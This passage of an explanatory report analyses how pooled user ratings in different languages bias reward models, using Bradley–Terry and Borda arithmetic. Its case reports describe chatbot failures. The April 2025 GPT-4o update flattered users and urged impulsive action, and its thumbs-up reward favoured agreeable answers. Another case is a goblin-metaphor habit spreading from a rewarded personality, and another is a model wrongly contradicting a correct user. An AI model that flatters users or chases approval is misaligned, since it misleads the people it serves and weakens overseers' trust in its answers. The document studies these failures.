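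GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in this experiment and judged the results. The experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable when raters apply it consistently. Ratings from real people in Brazil or India may not produce a similar effect, because people are less consistent than a judge with a written definition.

The team then used varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of comparisons by a separate set of paid raters in the same five countries:

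| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Because many people judged the same answers to the same prompt, researchers can compare their choices directly. Raters picked the best answer without saying whether it was good enough, so the dataset can show differences in taste but not in how good an answer must be for raters to accept it.

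Models can also write differently in different languages. Their answers varied a little more in values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some models shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. When asked to write an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, one model stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. On a real chatbot, a user writing in Hindi and one writing in English may therefore rate answers with different values even when they make the same request.

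### Differences between and within countries

In the Arena votes, prompt language explains very little about any single verdict. Based on the published percentages, it accounts for about 0.05% of the variance in whether a vote was "both are bad" across the seven named languages. All the prompt and conversation characteristics that Chen and colleagues measured, including language and difficulty, explain only about 2% of the variance within pairs of models. Single yes-or-no verdicts are always hard to predict, so a 3.6-point gap can still matter to a company that compares average satisfaction by language.

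When ratings reflect taste, the effect of pooling them across countries depends on how much preferences differ between countries compared with how much they differ between individuals in the same country. Suppose that 60% of people in each of two countries prefer a secular answer to a grieving user and 40% prefer a religious one. The secular answer wins whether the company pools the ratings or looks at each country separately, and 40% of people in each country get an answer they like less. If instead 90% prefer the secular answer in one country and 90% prefer the religious one in the other, pooling matters a great deal, because the country with more ratings determines the answer for both.

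The five-country survey resembles the first case, at least for values in everyday requests. Directness and politeness might resemble the second case, but the evidence for that comes from only three people per country.

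## What a reward model learns from pooled ratings, in theory

Pooled feedback can favor a group for reasons other than how many ratings it gives. A few formulas are enough to trace each effect from the ratings to the chatbot's answers. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a named work.

### A threshold model of the thumbs-up

In the model that Chen and colleagues used for Arena votes, a voter accepts every answer that reaches her threshold and rejects every answer that doesn't. People are less consistent than that. In a smoother version, a thumbs-up becomes likelier the further an answer's quality exceeds the threshold:

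P(thumbs-up) = σ(*a* × (*u* − *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *u* is the quality of the answer as the user perceives it, *t* is her group's rating threshold, and σ turns any number into a probability. The steepness, *a*, is how sharply the group distinguishes answers just above the threshold from those just below it.

| Quality minus threshold | Chance of a thumbs-up if *a* = 1 | Chance of a thumbs-up if *a* = 2 |
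|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

Only the difference between quality and threshold enters the formula. If a group's answers get one point better and its threshold also rises by one point, its thumbs ratings stay the same, so thumbs alone aren't enough to distinguish bad answers from high standards.

Groups are easier to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a thumbs-up divided by the chance of a thumbs-down. In this model the log-odds equal *a* × (*u* − *t*), so a stricter threshold lowers them by the same amount for every answer. Suppose that 70% of ratings are positive in one language and 40% in another, and that the answers within each language are about equally good. The log-odds are then 0.85 and −0.41, a difference of about 1.25. With a steepness of 1, either a threshold 1.25 points higher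 or answers 1.25 points worse would produce that gap. Selective rating can also produce it, since a group's log-odds fall by 1.39 if its dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate as its satisfied ones.

The same difference in strictness can produce percentage gaps of different sizes. A shift in log-odds that lowers a positive rate from 70% to 40% lowers a 95% rate only to 84%, so a strict group looks much stricter when the answers are mediocre than when they are excellent.

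### The Bradley–Terry model

For comparisons, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, *r*, and the chance that people prefer the first answer to the second depends on the difference between the scores:

P(first beats second) = e^(*r*₁) ÷ (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

An answer that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 in 73% of comparisons, and an answer that scores 5 beats one that scores 4 just as often.

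Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss over the comparisons as small as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. It is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 1.31 if it was 27%. With only two answers and plenty of data, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of wins, so an answer that wins 73% of the time ends up one point ahead.

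The threshold cancels out of this formula when one person judges both answers. The first answer exceeds her threshold by *u*₁ − *t* and the second by *u*₂ − *t*, so the difference is *u*₁ − *u*₂.

Differences in users' thresholds affect the comparisons if a developer builds them from the thumbs of different people. Suppose a strict user with a threshold of 1.5 rates answer X, which has a quality of 1, and a lenient user with a threshold of −0.5 rates answer Y, which has a quality of 0. With a steepness of 1, X gets a thumbs-up 38% of the time and Y 62% of the time. When only one answer gets a thumbs-up, it is Y 73% of the time, although both users would agree that X is better.

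Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that fitting this formula to a whole population produces the scores of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's combined choices, but who may not resemble any real person.

### Volume and taste

Suppose a chatbot can write in style S or style T. Group A supplies 90% of the comparisons and prefers S 60% of the time. Group B supplies 10% and prefers T 90% of the time. A reward model that can't tell the groups apart learns from the total:

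share that S wins = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

If the groups had equal weight, S would win 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% of comparisons, and T would be the better style. In Bradley–Terry scores, S is 0.20 ahead in the first case and 0.62 behind with equal weights.

S ranks higher whenever group A supplies more than 80% of the comparisons. Group A exceeds 80% if it has 60% more users than group B, sends 60% more messages per user and rates a 60% larger share of answers.

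The fair weighting depends on how many users each group has. If nine-tenths of the users belong to A, weighting the two groups equally counts each user in B nine times as heavily as each user in A. If the groups are the same size, pooling counts each user in A nine times as heavily as each user in B. Researchers have tested several remedies, including reweighting.

Training can then exaggerate a narrow lead. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the chatbot that training aims at:

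new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behavior, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all the answers to one prompt add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot originally writes each style half the time. With β at 1, a lead of 0.20 leads it to write S 55% of the time, the same share as in the comparisons. With β at 0.1, it writes S 88% of the time. Users in group B, who prefer T nine times out of ten, then get it about one time in eight.

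*PAFO* (2026) proposes a way to train reward models for separate groups. It treats a model trained on mixed data as the majority's model because the majority usually dominates the data. The arithmetic above supports this when the majority is large enough or the minority's preference is weak enough. For example, T would have won if A had supplied 75% of the comparisons.

Comparisons also omit how much the outcome matters to each group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who could get the grant and −1 point to the other 80%, who find it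 annoying. Its average value is positive (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2), but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that leave it out.

More data may not fix this. Gölz and colleagues define an alignment method's distortion as the best achievable average value to users divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. They construct a population in which a small minority strongly wants one particular answer and the majority slightly prefers each of the others. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison comes out 50–50. If each user gives a single comparison, no method can find the answer the minority strongly wants, because all the answers look the same in the data.

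The size of the loss depends on how consistently people choose. If someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time, Gölz and colleagues' formula gives a distortion of at least 2.3 when there are many possible answers. For the standard method, their upper limit is about 5.5 if nothing holds the chatbot to its original behavior. With such a constraint, the distortion can be far larger. These figures are for worst-case populations, and the distortion with real users may be far lower.

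### Borda count with three answers

When there are only two answers, a reward model favors the one most people prefer. With three or more, it can favor an answer that most people would reject in a direct choice with another answer.

Suppose a chatbot can write a blunt, courteous or flowery letter. Group A, 60% of the raters, ranks them in that order from best to worst. Group B, the other 40%, ranks courteous first, flowery second and blunt last. Raters always pick the letter they rank higher, and they see every pair equally often.

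| Letter | Wins against blunt | Wins against courteous | Wins against flowery | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Courteous | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Flowery | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The blunt letter beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, but the courteous letter gets the highest score, so training would favor it.

The average in the table is the Borda count, which is also used to decide elections. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

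This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its wins in the data. The fitted scores predict that the blunt letter beats the courteous one 42% of the time and the flowery one 78% of the time. It actually beats each of them 60% of the time, so both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the same 120%. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so the answer with the most total wins must have the highest score.

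The courteous letter leads because everyone prefers it to the flowery letter, which nobody ranks first. If the company never showed the flowery letter, the blunt one would win 60 to 40. Gölz and colleagues give a version of the Borda count that weights each opponent by how often it appears. With this weighting, if the company draws both letters of each pair at random from a pool, the courteous letter comes first only when flowery letters make up more than a fifth of the pool. The answer a group gets can therefore depend on which other answers the chatbot writes.

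Answers that divide raters do poorly under this rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated answers numbered from 0 to 1. Answers below 0.8 were worth their own number to every rater, while the rest were worth twice their number to half of the raters and nothing to the other half. Each answer's average value therefore equaled its number, so answers near 1 were the best on average. But the fitted scores followed the Borda count, under which an answer just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons and one at 0.9 wins about half. In the same way, an answer that raters in one country love and raters in another can't use would lose to a moderately good one, even if it were worth more on average.

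Raters can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in group A claimed to prefer the flowery letter to the courteous one, the courteous letter's average would fall to 40%, the flowery letter's would rise to 50%, and the blunt letter would win with 60%. Ordinary users who rate only occasionally are unlikely to coordinate like this, but an organized group could.

Sometimes no scores can fit the comparisons exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes three answers in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. Three equally large groups would produce this pattern if they ranked the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The score differences around the circle must add up to zero, but the log-odds they would have to match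 add up to 2.08. Each answer wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best-fitting model gives all three the same score, even though every rater has a favorite.

### Differences in scale use

Star ratings do record how strongly people feel, but a reward model can only use that information if the groups use the stars in the same way. Suppose equal numbers of people in groups A and B rate the two styles:

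| | Style S | Style T | Preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 1 | S, by 4 points |
| Group B | 2 | 4 | T, by 2 points |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | S, by 1 point |

Reward models are usually trained on star ratings by least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this method learns the average rating, here 3.5 for S and 2.5 for T, so S leads by a full point even though the groups split evenly. Group B would need twice as many raters as A to cancel the lead.

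Group A may care more about the difference, or it may have an extreme response style, meaning that it uses more of the scale to express the same strength of preference. If it cares more, the average is a good summary and would also keep the Pell Grant information that comparisons discard. If it has an extreme response style, the average gives A an advantage it shouldn't have. Dividing each group's ratings by their spread would restore the tie in both cases.

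In comparisons, A picks S and B picks T, so the result is a tie. Thumbs ratings also give a tie if people press thumbs-up for anything they would rate 4 or 5 and thumbs-down for the rest.

Differences in steepness are harder to avoid. Suppose S is one point above A's threshold and T one point below it, while the reverse is true for B. If the steepness is 2 in A and 0.5 in B, people in A approve of S 88% of the time and T 12%, and people in B approve of S 38% of the time and T 62%. On average, S gets 63% approval and T 37%, although the two groups' preferences are equal and opposite. If steepness affects choices between answers in the same way, S also wins about 63% of the comparisons. B's ratings might be less consistent because its users read the answers in a second language, or because the button's label is unclear in translation.

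### Differences in level

A group with a strict threshold gives everything lower ratings. In principle this doesn't affect training, because a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels out.

Suppose two answers to one prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, the chatbot originally writes each half the time, and β is 1. After training, it writes the first with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 73%. If the rewards are 5 and 4, the probability is e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e⁴), which is also 73% because the extra e³ cancels. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change either, since it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves in general that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards changes neither the preferences they imply nor the best chatbot.

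Strict raters in one country are therefore harmless as long as they lower the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. Every answer to a Portuguese prompt might score a point lower than an equally good answer to an English one, but the chatbot never has to choose between answers to different prompts.

Some training methods are sensitive to the constant anyway. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, compares each reward with an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a constant to the rewards changes PPO's updates if the estimates start at the same values. According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) standardizes the rewards among several answers to the same prompt, which removes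 any constant they share.

The constant also matters when a company uses scores to select training examples from all prompts together. Suppose it pools equal numbers of answers in two languages and keeps the 30% with the highest scores. Scores average 0.85 in the first language and −0.41 in the second, the log-odds for positive rates of 70% and 40%. In both languages, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the answers in the first language are kept, against 10% in the second, so 83% of the selected examples are in the first language.

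Removing the constant isn't clearly better, because the constant can carry information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted from each score the average score of several other answers to the same prompt, which left the ranking within every prompt unchanged. They then selected the top 30% of answers in a dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. The subtraction lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six of their main reward models. In their data, prompts whose answers scored higher tended to have better answers. If the gap between two languages came from worse answers in one of them, subtracting it would cause more of those worse answers to be selected.

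The reward model does more harm if it attributes the gap to the language of the answer instead of the language of the prompt. In a log of thumbs, nearly every Portuguese prompt has a Portuguese answer and nearly every English prompt has an English one, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Learning to give lower rewards for Portuguese prompts is harmless, because it shifts the reward of every answer to the same prompt by the same amount. But if the model learns to give lower rewards for Portuguese answers, it will score an English answer to a Portuguese prompt above an equally good Portuguese one.

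Suppose the chatbot originally answers Portuguese prompts in English 5% of the time, and the reward model penalizes Portuguese answers by the whole gap of 1.25. Training then raises the share of English answers to 39% with β at 0.5, and to 89% with β at 0.25. If the reward model attributes half of the gap to the prompt and half to the answer, the share still rises to 39% with β at 0.25. A strict rating threshold is enough to cause this shift even though nobody in the example prefers English answers, and some people have suggested the same explanation for ChatGPT's reported loss of Croatian.

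The data can separate the two explanations if it includes enough mixed cases, such as English answers to Portuguese prompts that Portuguese speakers rated. Comparisons are safer because the same person judges both answers, so her rating threshold cancels out. Comparisons would teach the model to prefer English only if raters who saw an English and a Portuguese answer to the same prompt chose the English one.

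A reward model can also pick up differences in rater strictness through features of the answer other than its language. If strict raters mostly ask legal questions, the model may learn to score legal wording lower. Differences in when ratings were collected can also look like differences between languages. Since Arena voters became harsher over time, a language whose users mostly arrived in 2024 would have lower ratings than one whose users arrived in 2023, even if both groups were equally strict on any given day.

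### Small groups and sparse data

A reward model that can tell groups apart still has to learn what each one wants, and for a small group it has little to learn from. Statisticians often handle this by combining the group's own data with everyone else's:

estimate = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*) × the group's own result + *k* ÷ (*n* + *k*) × the majority's result

Here *n* is the number of comparisons from the group. The formula treats the group as though it had *k* extra comparisons that came out like the majority's. The best value of *k* is large when groups usually resemble one another and single comparisons are noisy.

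Suppose that 90% of the small group prefers T, 40% of the majority does, and *k* is 100:

| Comparisons from the group | Weight on its own data | Estimated share that prefers T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 45% |
| 25 | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

With fewer than 25 comparisons, the model would choose S for a group that overwhelmingly wants T.

Neural networks don't calculate this formula, so it only approximates what a reward model does. But the same parameters process every group's comparisons, and a few examples from one group barely change what the model has learned from millions of other examples. The value of *k* for a real reward model is unknown and may vary with the subject.

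Using the majority's ratings to help predict a small group's preferences often improves the predictions. If only 40% of the small group preferred T, ten comparisons from that group would still show a majority for T about one time in six, and a model that relied on them alone would get the group's preference wrong. When tastes are as similar as in the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, the majority's data is a good guide to everyone's preferences. It is a poor guide for the groups that differ most from the majority, and a small amount of data can't show which groups those are.

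### When the reward model recognizes the language

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. The language of a prompt isn't hidden, because the prompt is part of that input. In the first example, if group A writes in English and group B in Portuguese, a flexible enough reward model can learn that S wins 60% of the time after English prompts and 10% after Portuguese ones. The chatbot can then write S for group A and T for group B.

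Pooling the data does no harm in this case, because the number of comparisons in a language matters, not its share of the total. A language with 1% of a million comparisons still has 10,000, which is plenty in the table above, and the other 99% can't override them. If the model can't recognize the group, only the group's share matters.

Recognizing the language also lets the reward model handle most differences in scale use. Within one language, a group that uses the whole scale produces rewards that are further apart but in the same order. Training then optimizes more strongly for reward in that language, as it would with a smaller β, though GRPO removes this effect by standardizing rewards. Differences in average rating become constants that depend only on the prompt, provided that the model doesn't attribute them to the answer.

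The escape fails for several kinds of users:

- People who share a language but live in different countries look alike unless the prompt contains a clue such as a place name or a currency. Mexicans and Spaniards, or English speakers in Nigeria and the United States, are in this position, and their ratings pool as if the model knew nothing.
- People who write to the chatbot in a second language, such as an Indian user who writes in English, pool with that language's native speakers.
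- Speakers of languages with little data get an estimate close to the majority's.
- A minority within one language remains outvoted, because the model sees no difference between its prompts and everyone else's.

The model must also keep the information it receives. Dong and colleagues analyze reward models that turn the prompt and answer into a list of numbers and calculate a score from that list. Two answers with the same list must get the same score. A longer list can keep more distinctions, such as between two levels of politeness, but it also exposes more disagreements that no single score can fit. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with three sets of real preferences, a medium-length list often fitted best.

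A reward model that recognizes a group may still treat it badly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that Skywork, a widely available reward model, gives the same answer a higher reward when the prompt suggests a white or male user. The difference was larger for answers that the chatbot wrote to those prompts, so training on each prompt separately can teach the chatbot to answer the groups differently. A difference that was the same for every answer would not have this effect. A reward model that recognized Portuguese could similarly learn an accidental difference from noisy ratings, which could then teach the chatbot to answer differently in Portuguese.

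### Effects in thumbs, stars and comparisons

The three middle columns below assume that the reward model can't distinguish the groups and that the same person judges both answers in each comparison. The last row is an exception, because its effect arises only when the model can distinguish the groups.

| Effect | Thumbs | Stars | Comparisons | Does recognizing the language remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
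| The group with more ratings imposes its taste | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough data in each language |
| A group that uses more of the scale counts for more | No, there are only two options | Yes | No | Mostly |
| A group that judges more consistently counts for more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A strict threshold lowers a group's ratings | Yes | Yes | No, unless raters can reject both answers | Yes, if the model credits the gap to the prompt |
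| Strong feelings count no more than weak ones | Mostly | No, if everyone uses the scale alike | Yes | Only between languages |
| A small group's estimate moves toward the majority's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

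## Case reports from deployed chatbots

The Portuguese example in the previous section showed how a strict rating threshold could lead a chatbot to stop using a language after training. According to one story, this has already happened with Croatian, but the evidence is secondhand. OpenAI has itself described two other cases in which a reward had effects the company didn't intend.

### The Croatian story

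*Lost in Translation*, a blog post from about 2025 by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats a story that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users gave too many of its answers a thumbs-down. Ciklopea calls it a popular story from the AI community, but its origin is unclear, and the post gives no source, model, date or data. The story is therefore an anecdote, and Ciklopea has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of AI translation.

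It is unclear whether "stopped speaking Croatian" means that the chatbot answered Croatian questions in English, switched to Serbian, or mixed Serbian with Croatian. Most of Ciklopea's post concerns mixing. In one of its examples, a Croatian message to a customer about his account being closed for technical reasons has the word for "technical" in Serbian Cyrillic. Users who received many sentences like that had good reason to press thumbs-down.

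Ciklopea also offers a rival explanation for bad Croatian. Developers have less high-quality text in Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Slovenian than in larger languages, and models blend the four because their structures are similar. If the story has some truth in it, events could therefore have run in at least three ways:

- Croatian users rated more strictly than others, and training penalized Croatian answers that were as good as the English ones.
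- The Croatian answers were poor, users rated them accordingly, and training made the chatbot avoid Croatian.
- Something unrelated to ratings, such as a change in the training text, damaged the chatbot's Croatian, and the thumbs-downs came afterwards.

Rating habits are to blame only in the first version. In the second, the chatbot's Croatian really was faulty, but thumbs data would still have caused the loss, because the company would have been training the chatbot to stop using Croatian instead of improving it.

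In this story, the harm would come from comparing Croatian speakers' absolute ratings with everyone else's. Nearly all ratings of Croatian answers come from Croatian speakers, so this differs from the usual worry about pooled feedback, in which a large group outvotes a small one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Croatian story depends on a company training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI has confirmed doing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

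The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. It has not published the signals' weights or said what the primary one consists of.

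An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points above the frank one. If thumbs make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer still leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. Suppose another change adds 0.6 points to the flattering answer's total reward. Without the thumbs signal, the frank answer would still lead by 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points. With both changes, it trails by 0.1, and training starts to favor flattery.

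Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers from OpenAI's description that the company trained a reward model to predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. He thinks the chatbot could then raise its score on that model too easily. This is an outsider's reading, but if it is right, differences in rating thresholds between countries could have affected the reward.

Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A user who asks for an opinion on her own poem has a stake in the reply that a paid rater doesn't. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users always have this problem. Paid raters would avoid it, but a company would have to hire them in each country to learn what people there want.

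Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gives a different explanation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* quotes him as tracing the flattery to ChatGPT's memory feature, which was originally meant to show users the profile it had built of them. People reacted badly to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", and he claims that training toward flattery followed. OpenAI doesn't mention this in its account, and Parakhin was not describing his own company's product.

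### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

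The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' choices between two answers. If training teaches a model to get thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will record the flattery as an improvement.

OpenAI says it looks at aggregate results in these tests, which could also hide a decline in a language with few users. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and 100 of them write in that language. If each person receives 20 answers and users rate 0.6% of them, the rate among Google's developers, those 100 people give 12 ratings. If their approval falls from 80% to 40% but approval rises by one point everywhere else, overall approval still rises by about 0.6 points. OpenAI may check languages separately, but it doesn't mention doing so in its account.

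That account gives no ratings by country or language, and users everywhere may have rewarded flattery to the same degree. The case is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help change a deployed chatbot's behavior in a way its makers didn't want, though OpenAI attributes the behavior to a combination of changes.

### When thumbs began to count

The plausibility of the Croatian story depends partly on when OpenAI first used a thumbs-based reward. In his commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe takes the April 2025 update to be the first to include one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had the same impression and was surprised, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Lowe considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

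If they are right and the Croatian story is older than the update, a thumbs-based reward can't explain it. If the story is about the update, Croatian users had only a few days to notice the change before OpenAI withdrew the update.

However, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs as one of the user signals the company already used to teach its models. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI may previously have used thumbs to choose training examples or compare versions, and only later as a direct reward. Choosing examples by rating can also favor some languages over others, so the Croatian story would still be possible under the earlier practice. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs as a reward when it explained the failure, so later models may have the same weakness.

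### The goblin habit

In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for Nerdy, a personality that users could select. OpenAI had written Nerdy's instructions to make the chatbot playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, but had also unintentionally rewarded metaphors with creatures in them.

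ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" first became clear in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when use of the words rose by 175% and 52% respectively. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at which conversations contained them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On those figures, mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

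OpenAI then compared answers to the same task that did and didn't mention the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers that mentioned them higher. That explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not in other conversations, so the company tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the instructions were present.

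OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers then became example answers for further training, which made goblins still more common. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 was never available with that personality, but it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

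The evidence that Nerdy training caused the wider habit is strong but indirect. Something else that affected all conversations could have made the two rates rise together, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward. The 2.5% figure is a share of conversations with users, and the Nerdy reward may have made up a larger share of the training. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people's ratings contributed to the reward.

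### Spread beyond the rewarded group

The goblin case weakens the previous section's argument that pooling does little harm if the reward model recognizes the language of a prompt. The chatbot also has to keep the styles it learns for different languages separate. OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only under the Nerdy instructions, but the chatbot also mentioned them without those instructions. Similarly, if Portuguese ratings rewarded a flowery opening, English speakers might start to see it too, even with a reward model that handled each language correctly.

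Habits could spread this way from a small group of users to a large one. The word "goblin" appeared in responses to people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, and they received 97.5% of all responses. It is uncertain whether habits would spread between languages as they do between personality settings. Because languages use different words, a model might keep its habits in each language more separate, and a verbal tic such as "goblin" would at least need translating.

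Independent research has found that narrow parts of the training data can affect unrelated conversations. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behavior, and that models also learn accidental patterns from these chunks. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it was not and that the correct answer was 13. Something in the form of the question apparently triggered a habit of correcting people.

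Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for prompts that provoke a given kind of misplaced behavior. It generates prompts from combinations of features, such as subject or language, scores the answers, and gives more weight to features that appeared with the worst answers. The tool returned 75 results for each model, and the share in which the model wrongly contradicted the user ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3. Because the search looks for failures, these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The failures mostly persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they weren't flukes of wording.

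Tülu 3's developers have released all its training data, so Murray and colleagues could trace failures to patterns in the example answers and test the cause by changing the data, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT. The patterns didn't come from user ratings, but they survived the reinforcement learning that followed. A model can detect a prompt's language as readily as the form of a question, so it could learn accidental associations with language in the same way.

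### A stock phrase in Chinese

According to Wilkins's account in Futurism of a May 2026 WIRED report, ChatGPT often answers questions in Chinese with a phrase that literally means "I will catch you steadily", to signal that it is willing to talk. Chinese users have turned the phrase into a joke.

The cause is unproven. A summary of the WIRED report, *ChatGPT Has 'Goblin' Mania in the US*, lists awkward translation, English-centered training data, and training that may reward flattery as possible causes. Only the last involves ratings, and those ratings could have come from users in any country if a reassuring manner spread from English to Chinese. According to the summary, Chinese users say newer Claude and DeepSeek models now use the phrase too. If so, user ratings of ChatGPT's answers can't be the whole explanation unless the other models learned the phrase from ChatGPT's text.

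Ratings of single answers are also badly suited to stopping such habits. Wilkins quotes someone who complains of having no way to tell a model that good writing stops being good after ten repetitions. A user who sees the phrase for the first time may find it kind and press thumbs-up, but nobody's rating covers the hundred other conversations in which it appears. OpenAI makes a similar point, noting that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

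### Which cases become public

Users and employees noticed the goblins because they were funny and anyone could search for the word. The public learned of OpenAI's countermeasure before the company explained it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI had posted the instructions for its programming tool online, in which it twice told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

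A change in how courteous ChatGPT is in Croatian would be much harder to spot, because there is no single word to count and few people at an American company would read the answers. The lack of well-documented cases involving countries is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare. The known cases also can't show that such effects are common, because companies choose which failures to describe and outsiders don't know how many rewards they have used without side effects.

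### How to check the Croatian story

OpenAI's goblin investigation offers a model for checking the Croatian story. The company would start by measuring how often each version of the chatbot answered Croatian prompts in Croatian. If the share never fell, there would be nothing to explain. If it did fall, these checks could help separate the three explanations:

| Check | Strict raters | Poor Croatian answers | Cause unrelated to ratings |
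|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-downs before the change | High | High | Not necessarily high |
| Fluent readers' opinion of the answers before the change | As good as the English ones | Worse | Either |
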